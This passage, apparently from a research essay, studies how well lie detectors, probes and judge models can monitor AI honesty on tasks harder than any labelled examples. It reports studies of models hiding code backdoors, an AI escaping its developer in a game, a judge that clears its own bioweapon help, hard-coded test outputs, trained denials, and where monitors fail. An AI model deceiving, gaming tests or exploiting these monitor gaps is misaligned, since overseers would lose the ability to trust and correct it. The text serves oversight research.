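Suppose an evaluator has labels for items from b = −2 to b = 0, and two invented curves could describe the monitor's accuracy. The first is the chance-floor formula with an ability of 2 and a discrimination of 1:

P₁ = 0.5 + 0.5σ(2 − b).

The second is

P₂ = 0.5 + 0.5(0.7 + 0.3σ(1.17(0.43 − b))).

Under the second curve, the monitor has usable evidence on 70% of items however hard they are, and difficulty affects only the other 30%. The monitor's accuracy therefore levels off at 85% instead of falling to chance. The last column of the table gives the number of labelled items needed at each difficulty to distinguish the curves at a 5% significance level with 80% power.

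| Difficulty b | First curve | Second curve | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 99.1% | 99.2% | over 100,000 |
| −1 | 97.6% | 97.6% | over 100,000 |
| 0 | 94.0% | 94.3% | about 46,000 |
| 1 | 86.6% | 90.1% | about 680 |
| 2 | 75.0% | 87.1% | about 90 |
| 3 | 63.4% | 85.7% | about 30 |

Within the labelled range, the curves differ by at most about a third of a percentage point, so no realistic number of labels would distinguish them. At b = 3, about 30 labels would be enough to distinguish them, but there are none. The choice of curve matters there because a verdict provides 0.05 bits of information about the label under the first curve and 0.41 bits under the second.

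A confidence interval doesn't reveal the problem, because it allows for sampling error but is calculated as if the formula were correct. If the evaluator fits the first curve to 1,000 items spread evenly over the labelled range, with the discrimination fixed at 1, the 95% interval for accuracy at b = 3 is about 60% to 68%. This excludes 86%, even though the data contain no evidence against that figure. A criterion that penalises extra parameters would also favour the first curve, but only because it has fewer of them.

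Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) had the reverse of this problem in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which places 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They modelled each score with the two-parameter formula, treating AI models as test takers and benchmarks as items. Few models had done well on the newest benchmarks, so most of their data came from the flat lower end of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the hardest benchmarks are probably too high. A monitor tested on easy questions has most of its results at the flat upper end, where many curves are close together.

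### Why anchor items don't solve the problem

Testing programmes regularly compare exams with different questions, taken by different people. If this year's average score is lower, the questions may be harder or the candidates weaker. A common solution is to include a shared set of questions, called an anchor. In the version the US National Academies describe, one group takes tests A and C and another takes tests B and C. Results on C show how much the groups differ in ability, and the remaining difference between A and B reflects their difficulty. The SAT, a US college admissions exam, used an anchor in 1941, according to *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025).

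Item response theory makes it simple to put a new exam on an existing difficulty scale. Suppose the new exam includes some old questions whose average difficulty on that scale is 0.4. When software fits the new exam separately, it sets a new zero point, and the same questions average −0.3. Under the Rasch model, adding 0.7 to every difficulty in the new fit puts the whole exam on the old scale.

This works only if the anchor questions are representative of both exams and keep their properties. The OECD, which runs the international PISA tests of 15-year-olds, requires successive tests to share enough questions and checks that those questions still measure the same thing. When PISA moved to computers and changed its scoring methods in 2015, the OECD added the uncertainty from these changes to its trend estimates.

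Test takers can also link separately fitted groups of questions. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), the same language models answered every question, so the groups could be put on one scale. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) extends a scale upwards by generating new questions near a model's limit when the model's ability lies outside the range that the anchor questions cover.

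All of these methods require labels showing which responses were correct. An evaluator can give a monitor a mixture of labelled anchor items and unlabelled tasks, but the anchor items only measure the monitor's ability again, and the evaluator cannot check the monitor's verdicts on the unlabelled tasks. Other evidence, such as the time experts spend on a task, might place it at b = 3, but the evaluator would still not know whether the monitor is 63% or 86% accurate at that difficulty.

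### Withholding the hardest labels

An evaluator can practise extrapolating within the labelled range by adding a prediction to the easy-to-hard experiments. The evaluator trains the monitor and fits its curve on easier questions, then records a predicted accuracy for the hardest ones before scoring the monitor on them. Ordinary cross-validation cannot replace this because it holds out random questions, which are no harder on average than the others.

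If the labels in the example extended to b = 1, the evaluator could fit both curves up to b = 0 and check their predictions at b = 1, 87% and 90%, against the labels. About 680 labelled questions would usually show which prediction was right. A third curve could still match the second up to b = 1 and then drop, so a correct prediction makes some curves less plausible but doesn't establish how reliable the monitor is at b = 3.

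The practice jump should be as long as the real one. If labels end at b = 1 and the monitor's real tasks are around b = 3, the evaluator should fit the curve to questions up to b = −1 and test it at b = 1. Short jumps can mislead, as they would have with Kordi and colleagues' fine-tuned models, which improved on slightly harder questions but not on much harder ones.

Once the evaluator has revised the monitor in response to the results, a fair test needs new hard questions.

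Even a carefully run test uses questions that people eventually managed to label. The features that made labelling possible, such as a short and definite answer, may also make it easier for a monitor to detect the truth. The test could therefore overestimate the monitor's reliability on questions that lack those features.

### Late answers and machine-checked answers

Some questions are hard to answer but easy to check. Finding the prime factors of a very large number can be infeasible, but a computer can multiply two proposed factors almost instantly. Other questions, such as forecasts, become easy to label later. An evaluator can record a monitor's verdicts on both kinds and score them once the answers can be checked.

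Researchers can also design tasks with known answers. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had one AI model hide a backdoor in a working program and supply an input that triggers it. Running the program on that input proves that the backdoor exists, even if the model reviewing the code misses it. However, these backdoors were simpler than real attacks and often obvious to people.

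The main weakness of these methods is that tasks with checkable answers may not represent the others. Suppose 20% of the tasks at b = 3 are checkable, and a monitor is right on 85% of those. If it is right on 60% of the rest, its overall accuracy is 65%. Without an assumption about the rest, its overall accuracy could be from 17% to 97%.

Waiting for answers causes two further problems. Questions that resolve early may be easier than those that take years. Developers may also have retrained or replaced the monitored model by the time the answers arrive, so the old results may not apply to the new one.

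### Difficulty estimated from activations

Difficulty probes don't need an answer key for a new question, so an operator could use them to detect tasks harder than any labelled question. But they tend to underestimate the difficulty of the hardest questions.

Suppose a linear regression's estimates correlate at 0.85 with true difficulty, about as well as the best probes for human difficulty. A question three standard deviations harder than average then gets an average estimate of 3 × 0.85², or about 2.2. On the first curve, an evaluator would expect the monitor to be 73% accurate on such questions, but it would actually be 63% accurate. The E2H-AMC contest scores used to train several of these probes stop at 1, the score of the hardest problem, so the training data contain no harder problems.

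Predicting whether the model itself will succeed is less reliable, especially when the model reasons for longer. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics problems and counted it as successful if the most common of its five answers was correct. Between low and high reasoning effort, its success rate rose from 87% to 92%, while the AUROC of a linear probe that predicted success before the model began its answer fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network reached 0.76 at high effort, so the activations still contained information that the linear probe missed.

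A difficulty probe and an honesty monitor may also fail together, because both use the same model's activations. Unfamiliar material could cause the probe to rate a hard question as easy and the monitor to classify a false statement as true.

### Agreement between monitors

Several monitors can check one another without labels. In *How To Grade a Test Without Knowing the Answers*, Bachrach, Minka and colleagues (2012) showed how to estimate people's abilities, the difficulty of questions and the correct answers together. Their model is close to the chance-floor formula and assumes that people who don't know an answer pick an option at random. Random guessers rarely settle on the same wrong answer, so agreement is evidence that an answer is correct. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) also applies item response theory without an answer key, by comparing language models'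 responses with one another.

For true/false verdicts with independent errors, the calculation is short. If two monitors have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and agree on a share A of items, then

2A − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

Three monitors give three such equations, enough to solve for their three accuracies. If every pair agrees on 68% of items, the three monitors are either all 80% accurate or all 20% accurate. Bachrach and colleagues exclude the 20% solution by assuming in their model that people who don't know the answer guess at random.

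Probes can violate this assumption by all learning the same misleading feature. Suppose three probes track popular belief, each matching it on 80% of items, with independent mismatches. Every pair then agrees on 68% of items. If popular belief is right on only 30% of the hard items, each probe is right on 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 38% of them. The agreement calculation gives 80%, which is how often the probes match popular belief. Adding labelled easy items would not correct the estimate, because popular belief is mostly right on those.

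Disagreement between monitors is stronger evidence about their reliability than agreement. When two monitors give opposite verdicts on the same statement, one is wrong, so their error rates add up to at least the share of statements on which they disagree. This holds whether or not their errors are independent. If two monitors both follow the second curve, their error rates add up to 29% at b = 3. Two monitors that disagree on 46% of statements at that difficulty, as two independent monitors on the first curve would, therefore can't both be on the second curve. But if two monitors agree on nearly everything, they may both be right or may share the same mistakes.

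### Consistency checks

An evaluator can apply the same reasoning to a single monitor by giving it a statement and its negation. If the monitor scores both as true, one verdict is wrong. Passing the test proves little, because a monitor that tracked popular belief would pass whenever popular belief was consistent.

Another check is to run the monitored model repeatedly and trust the answers that stay the same. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) tested this with four language models acting as agents. Each model searched a set of documents to answer 200 multi-step questions, attempting each question ten times. Mehta counted a model as consistent on a question if its ten attempts used at most two different sequences of actions. The models were right on 82% to 87% of the questions they handled consistently and 41% to 65% of those on which they used four or more sequences.

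The check was much less reassuring on hard questions. Mehta classed 36 questions as hard because the four models' average success rate on each was below 40%. If each model's attempts at a question count as one case, 61 hard cases were consistent, and automatic marking rejected the most common answer in 52 of them.

About 30% of those 52 answers were correct but worded differently from the answer key, such as "Kelly Osbourne" instead of "Kelly Lee Osbourne". Counting them as correct leaves about 36 wrong answers out of 61, or roughly 60%. Mehta also defined hard questions by the same models' failures, so the high error rate follows partly from the definition. Under more lenient marking, consistent cases were still right more often than inconsistent ones, by 9 to 16 percentage points. Consistency therefore helped somewhat to predict correctness on hard questions, but an operator who expected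 consistent answers to be right 82% to 87% of the time would have greatly overestimated their accuracy.

Repeated runs may also miss a larger share of a stronger model's errors. In Mehta's tests, 61% of the errors by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most accurate of the four models, were consistent, compared with 25% for Llama 3.1 70B. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern on science questions. They sampled 15 extra answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

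Tan and colleagues then measured how well several detectors separated each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROC across four models and two datasets. They tested each probe on a dataset other than the one used to train it.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Variation among sampled answers | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on the model that answered | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
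| Same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

The first detector was bound to do badly on self-consistent errors, since the sampled answers never varied. But the probes also did worse, which suggests that when the model repeats the same mistake, its activations look more like those for a correct answer.

Reading a second model's activations helped because different models often make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Some of the improvement probably came from the second model's greater knowledge. On answers from a 7-billion-parameter model, a probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama alone scored 0.87, compared with 0.83 for a probe on the original model. Adding a 3-billion-parameter model raised the original score by only 0.01 to 0.02. An overseer of the most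 capable model has no stronger model to use, and the overlap in errors might exceed 9.6% on questions where all models have learned the same misconception.

### Predicting success from a capability gap

Engels and colleagues used their backdoor task and three other games to predict how well a weaker AI system can oversee a stronger one. In each game, a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini". They gave every model one Elo rating as a Guard, E_G, and another as a Houdini, E_H. Elo ratings come from chess, and the probability that the Guard wins is

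P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

This is the Rasch model in different units, as *Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model* (2024) points out for Elo ratings in general. Dividing the ratings by 173.7 turns the formula into σ(θ − b), where θ is the Guard's ability and b is the difficulty set by the Houdini's rating. A gap of 400 points is 2.3 Rasch units and changes the odds by a factor of ten. As in the Rasch model, adding the same constant to every rating leaves the predictions unchanged. However, the formula has no chance floor, and b describes the opponent instead of a question.

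A second formula predicts a model's rating in a game from its general capability, g, for which Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers:

- E = E₁ when g is below g₁
- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂
- E = E₂ when g is above g₂.

A model below g₁ is too weak to play the game well, and extra capability above g₂ no longer helps. To predict how well oversight of a future system will work, one estimates both players' general capabilities, converts them to game ratings, and puts the ratings into the first formula.

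The relationship between capability and skill differed across games. In Mafia, where villagers try to identify a hidden killer, Guards gained more from extra capability than Houdinis did. In Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not win more often. In Backdoor Code, capability helped Houdinis more, mainly because stronger models more often produced a working backdoor. In Wargames, a simulation of an AI trying to escape its developer, only the Guards clearly improved with capability.

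For a Houdini 400 points above the Guard in general capability, the predicted success rates were 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code, 9.4% in Wargames and 51.7% in Debate. The Debate rate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random.

These predictions can cover oversight in steps, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Adding steps narrows the capability gap at each one, which makes each step safer, but every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose the first Guard and the final Houdini have equal game ratings but are 400 points apart in general capability, and both roles gain one rating point per point of capability. The formula gives a 50% chance of success with one step, 58% with two and 52% with four.

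The capability gap is harder to define for an honesty monitor than for a Guard. A Guard's ability doesn't depend on which Houdini it faces, but a monitor's ability θ may rise along with b when the model it reads becomes more capable.

The predictions for a 400-point gap are also extrapolations. The models in the study had Arena ratings from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so any pair 400 points apart includes at least one model outside that range. Engels and colleagues assumed that the rating lines continue without levelling off, although their formula has an upper plateau, which models reached in a simple counting game.

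A plateau just beyond the tested range could reverse the result. Suppose a Guard's game rating is 200 points above an equally capable Houdini's, and both ratings rise one point per point of capability. The Guard then wins 76% of games at every level of capability. If the Guard's rating stops rising at the edge of the tested range and the Houdini's does not, the Guard wins only 24% of games against an equally capable Houdini 400 capability points beyond that edge. Both possibilities fit the tested models equally well.

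## Using a monitor on tasks no one can label

Anyone who runs a monitor on tasks harder than any labelled question needs to set rules in advance for when to act on its verdicts and what to use instead when they stop being informative.

### Reporting a score with its range of validity

A thermometer comes with a range of temperatures over which it is accurate. A monitor's score needs a similar statement, because a low suspicion score that means a lot on trivia may mean nothing on a research problem. An invented lie detector could come with this one:

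| Property | Value |
|---|---|
| What the score measures | Whether an answer contradicts what the model says under neutral questioning |
| Model | One named version, with a new test after any further training |
| Kinds of task tested | Contest mathematics and medical exam questions, in English |
| Difficulty scale | Human test results |
| Standard | Recall of at least 50% at 1% false positives |
| Cut-off difficulty | 0.7, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 1.0 |
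| Hardest labelled band | 1.5 |

For high-stakes decisions, the operator should use the lower end of the interval and stop relying on the monitor at 0.4. If the monitor had still met the standard in the hardest labelled band, the operator could rely on it only up to that band, even if the fitted curve looked good beyond it.

The statement lists kinds of task because a monitor can also fail on an easy question of an unfamiliar kind. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, saw this happen in Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection competition held in July 2026. Their retrospective describes more than ten linear probes that often did well on the development data but dropped towards chance on new data. Afterwards, the researchers ran five probes on a wide collection of deception datasets. Each probe did very well on some datasets but ranked deceptive answers below honest ones on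 at least one other.

Their final entry used a single probe, and only when the transcript included tool use and a language model reading the text found no factual claims to check.

### Sending hard tasks to other checks

Operators often save reviewers' time by sending them only the answers that a monitor flags. This fails on tasks harder than the cut-off, because the monitor flags few of the lies there. Routing by difficulty sends every hard task to another check, whatever the monitor's score. Experts might work through the answer in steps small enough to verify, or the operator might run the model's code against tests or wait before acting on the answer.

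The operator can only estimate a new task's difficulty and has to allow for error. Suppose difficulties follow a normal curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the monitor is good enough for tasks below the cut-off of 0.7, which make up 76% of the total. If a regression's estimates correlate with true difficulty at 0.85, true difficulty scatters around the estimate with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.85²), or 0.53. To be 95% sure that a task is below the cut-off, the operator needs an estimate below 0.7 − 1.64 × 0.53, or about −0.17. Only 42% of tasks have an estimate that low, so the operator can safely use the monitor on far fewer tasks than it is good enough for.

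On tasks past the cut-off, the absence of a flag is almost no evidence of honesty. Suppose one answer in ten is a lie and the threshold flags 1% of honest answers. At a separation of 3, an unflagged answer has a 2.7% chance of being a lie. At a separation of 0.5, the chance is 9.8%, almost what it was before the monitor ran. Flags on these tasks are still worth investigating, since even at a separation of 0.5 a flag raises the chance of a lie from 10% to 27%, provided the threshold hasn't drifted. Operators should log an unflagged hard task as "not assessed", because "no deception detected" implies that the answer passed.

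If there are more hard tasks than reviewers can handle, the operator has to limit what the model may do on the tasks they don't review, for example by blocking irreversible actions.

### How a 95% average hides chance performance

Suppose a monitor judges 1,000 answers, half of them lies at every level of difficulty.

| Tasks | Number | Correct verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest nine tenths | 900 | 900 | 100% |
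| Hardest tenth | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

A second monitor that is 95% accurate at every level of difficulty has the same average accuracy but would be far more useful on the tasks that people can't check. Perfect accuracy on the other 900 tasks is unrealistic, but if the first monitor were 99% accurate on them, its average would still be 94%.

Published averages for lie detectors hide similar gaps between datasets or types of lie, though the studies didn't sort their items by difficulty. In Aletheia's Quest, the organisers' baseline judge, a language model that read only the text, had an average AUROC of 0.76. According to EleutherAI, it scored 0.96 on one dataset and 0.56 on the other. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned language models to detect lies and reached an AUROC of 0.95 on types of lie in the training data, but only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types. Adding more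 types to the training data didn't close the gap.

An evaluator should therefore report the worst band of difficulty next to the average. However, the lowest of several noisy figures is biased downwards. If a monitor were 80% accurate in each of ten bands, with 100 tasks per band, its worst band would score about 74% on average. The evaluator can avoid this bias by deciding, before seeing any results, that the hardest band is the one that counts.

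The average is even more misleading if the model lies mostly on hard tasks, because the test spread the lies evenly across easy and hard ones. The next table shows what share of all lies the example monitor would catch. A monitor that performs at chance on hard tasks may flag half of the answers to them or almost none, depending on its threshold. Its accuracy on those tasks in a balanced test is 50% either way.

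| Share of lies in the hardest tenth | Lies caught if it flags half of hard answers | Lies caught if it flags 1% of hard answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 90% |
| 50% | 75% | 51% |
| 90% | 55% | 11% |

Lies could become concentrated on hard tasks without the model planning it. Training a model on people's judgements discourages the falsehoods that people notice, and people notice fewer falsehoods on hard tasks.

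### Training a model with help from a lie detector

Language models learn partly from reviewers' judgements of which of two answers is better. If a reviewer believes a plausible lie, the model learns to lie. Cundy and Gleave (2025) proposed Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD), which uses a probe to decide which answers should go to a more careful reviewer. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested SOLiD on models with up to 405 billion parameters.

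The researchers used DolusChat, a set of 65,000 examples that each pair a truthful answer with a deceptive one. In one example, an assistant knows that an activist's personal data has leaked to the company she is protesting against. When she asks how the preparations are going, the deceptive answer leaves out the leak. A linear probe scored each answer using the language model's activations at the end of the answer. Answers flagged by the probe went to an expensive reviewer and the rest to a cheap one. Both reviewers were simulated, with the cheap one preferring the lie to the truth 73% of the time and the expensive one 12% of the time. The researchers trained a reward model on these preferences, then used it to train the language model.

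The main measure was undetected deception, the share of the trained model's answers that were deceptive and escaped the detector. With the detector set to catch 99% of lies, this share fell from 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for the one with 405 billion. The trend was statistically robust when the detector caught at least 80% of lies.

Better detection may not be the main reason, because the detector's AUROC was above 0.98 at every size and larger models were already less deceptive before the final stage of training. In a regression, this initial level of deception mattered about as much as how strongly the reward model favoured undetected lies. The researchers also ran few experiments at the largest size, and a model that deceives undetected in one answer out of seven is still far from honest.

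The method worked less well when the detector's training data didn't match the new data. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the detector to catch 90% of lies, and the table shows the share of honest answers it wrongly flagged.

| Detector's training data | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat, as in the model's own training | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK scenarios | 3.7% | 43–67% |
| Simple true and false facts | 14% | – |

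At the upper end, reviewers would have to read two thirds of all honest answers, and the method would no longer save enough work to justify using it. The detector failed similarly when it was trained on other models' text and applied to an 8-billion-parameter model's own answers. At high recall, it flagged more than half of the honest ones.

These results are also better than an operator could expect on tasks without labels, because the researchers used labelled DolusChat answers to find the threshold that caught 90% of lies. An operator without such labels would have to keep the old threshold and would not know its recall or false-positive rate.

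The study didn't sort its examples by difficulty, but its simulated reviewers make it possible to work out what a decline would do. If the detector catches a share r of lies, the lie wins a comparison with probability

0.12r + 0.73(1 − r) = 0.73 − 0.61r.

If the monitor's recall is 95% on easy questions and 20% on hard ones, lies win 15% of comparisons on the easy questions and 61% on the hard ones. The same training run would then teach the model to be honest on easy questions and to lie on hard ones. Lies win more than half of comparisons when recall is below about 38%, and average recall over all questions could stay well above that even when recall on hard questions is below it.

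SOLiD-Defer, a version without the expensive reviewer, treats every flagged answer as bad. It kept undetected deception about as low as the full method did, even in a test where the false-positive rate reached roughly 50%. Hollinsworth and colleagues still link its success to a low false-positive rate. The rate matters because, under the reward scheme, a lie that escapes detection beats a falsely flagged honest answer 95% of the time. If the detector treats honest answers to hard questions as abnormal, SOLiD-Defer would penalise them most where honesty is hardest to check.

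### Reading activations or reading text

The main alternative to an internal monitor is a second language model that judges what the first one writes. FAR.AI's Deception Team (2026) argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that this judge must be both powerful and trustworthy, and that such judges will be hard to find as models improve. To show the risk with powerful judges, the team built a model that assessed dangerous answers accurately, except that it always declared its own help with bioweapons safe when it recognised it. To show the risk with weak judges, the team built a model that cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected output, then justified this at length. A small judge accepted the solution despite an explicit warning about this trick.

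They argue that a probe avoids both problems. It draws on the monitored model's own knowledge, so it doesn't need to be more capable than that model, and a linear classifier has no goals that would lead it to collude. A model's text may also contain no evidence of a lie. The team trained a model to use the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics and to deny doing so, and its denials were convincing unless the questioner gave a password.

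EleutherAI's results seem to support the opposite view. Its text-only method, which used a 9-billion-parameter judge to assess models with 27 to 120 billion parameters, reached an average AUROC of 0.926. Adding information from inside the models raised this only to 0.945.

A follow-up experiment suggests why the small judge did so well. The team picked 60 trivia questions that a Gemma model answered correctly five times out of five and 60 that it got wrong every time. They paired all 120 with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one", which was a lie only for the first 60. Although the replies were identical, three judges separated the lies from the honest replies with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether the judge could answer the question predicted the label even better, at 0.82. The judges were apparently using their own knowledge to estimate what the Gemma model knew.

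That shortcut fails on questions the judge can't answer, and the EleutherAI team doubt that a judge weaker than the monitored model will work well on them. Their competition result therefore gives little reassurance about hard tasks, and FAR.AI's argument is strongest on the questions the judge can't answer. But people need labelled examples to train and test probes, and access to a stronger model's activations doesn't show that a probe interprets them correctly. FAR.AI's team accept that a probe may generalise worse than a judge with broad knowledge of the world, and they consider it risky to deploy an untrusted model with lie detection as the only safeguard.

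### Internal monitors as a second line of defence

In the UK AI Security Institute's study, most of the detectors did poorly on trained lies, and Cooney and colleagues drew a stricter conclusion: current lie detectors "cannot support high-confidence claims about model beliefs". An auditor can still follow up a flag as a lead, as long as no one cites the lack of a flag as proof that a model is honest.

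Anthropic already uses internal monitors in this secondary role. It runs some in production but doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The need for them is growing because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

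The production monitors build on tools that translate activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, in which one model describes an activation in words and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The method needs no truth labels, so it isn't tied to a range of labelled examples as a probe is. But training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods, and such checks become more difficult as the questions get harder.

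A second monitor helps only to the extent that it catches lies the first one misses. Suppose a text judge catches 80% of lies and a probe catches 60%. Together they catch 92% if their misses are independent, but only 80% if the probe catches nothing that the judge misses. Both could easily fail on the same hard questions, so developers should measure what share of the judge's misses the probe catches at each level of difficulty, as far as labels allow.
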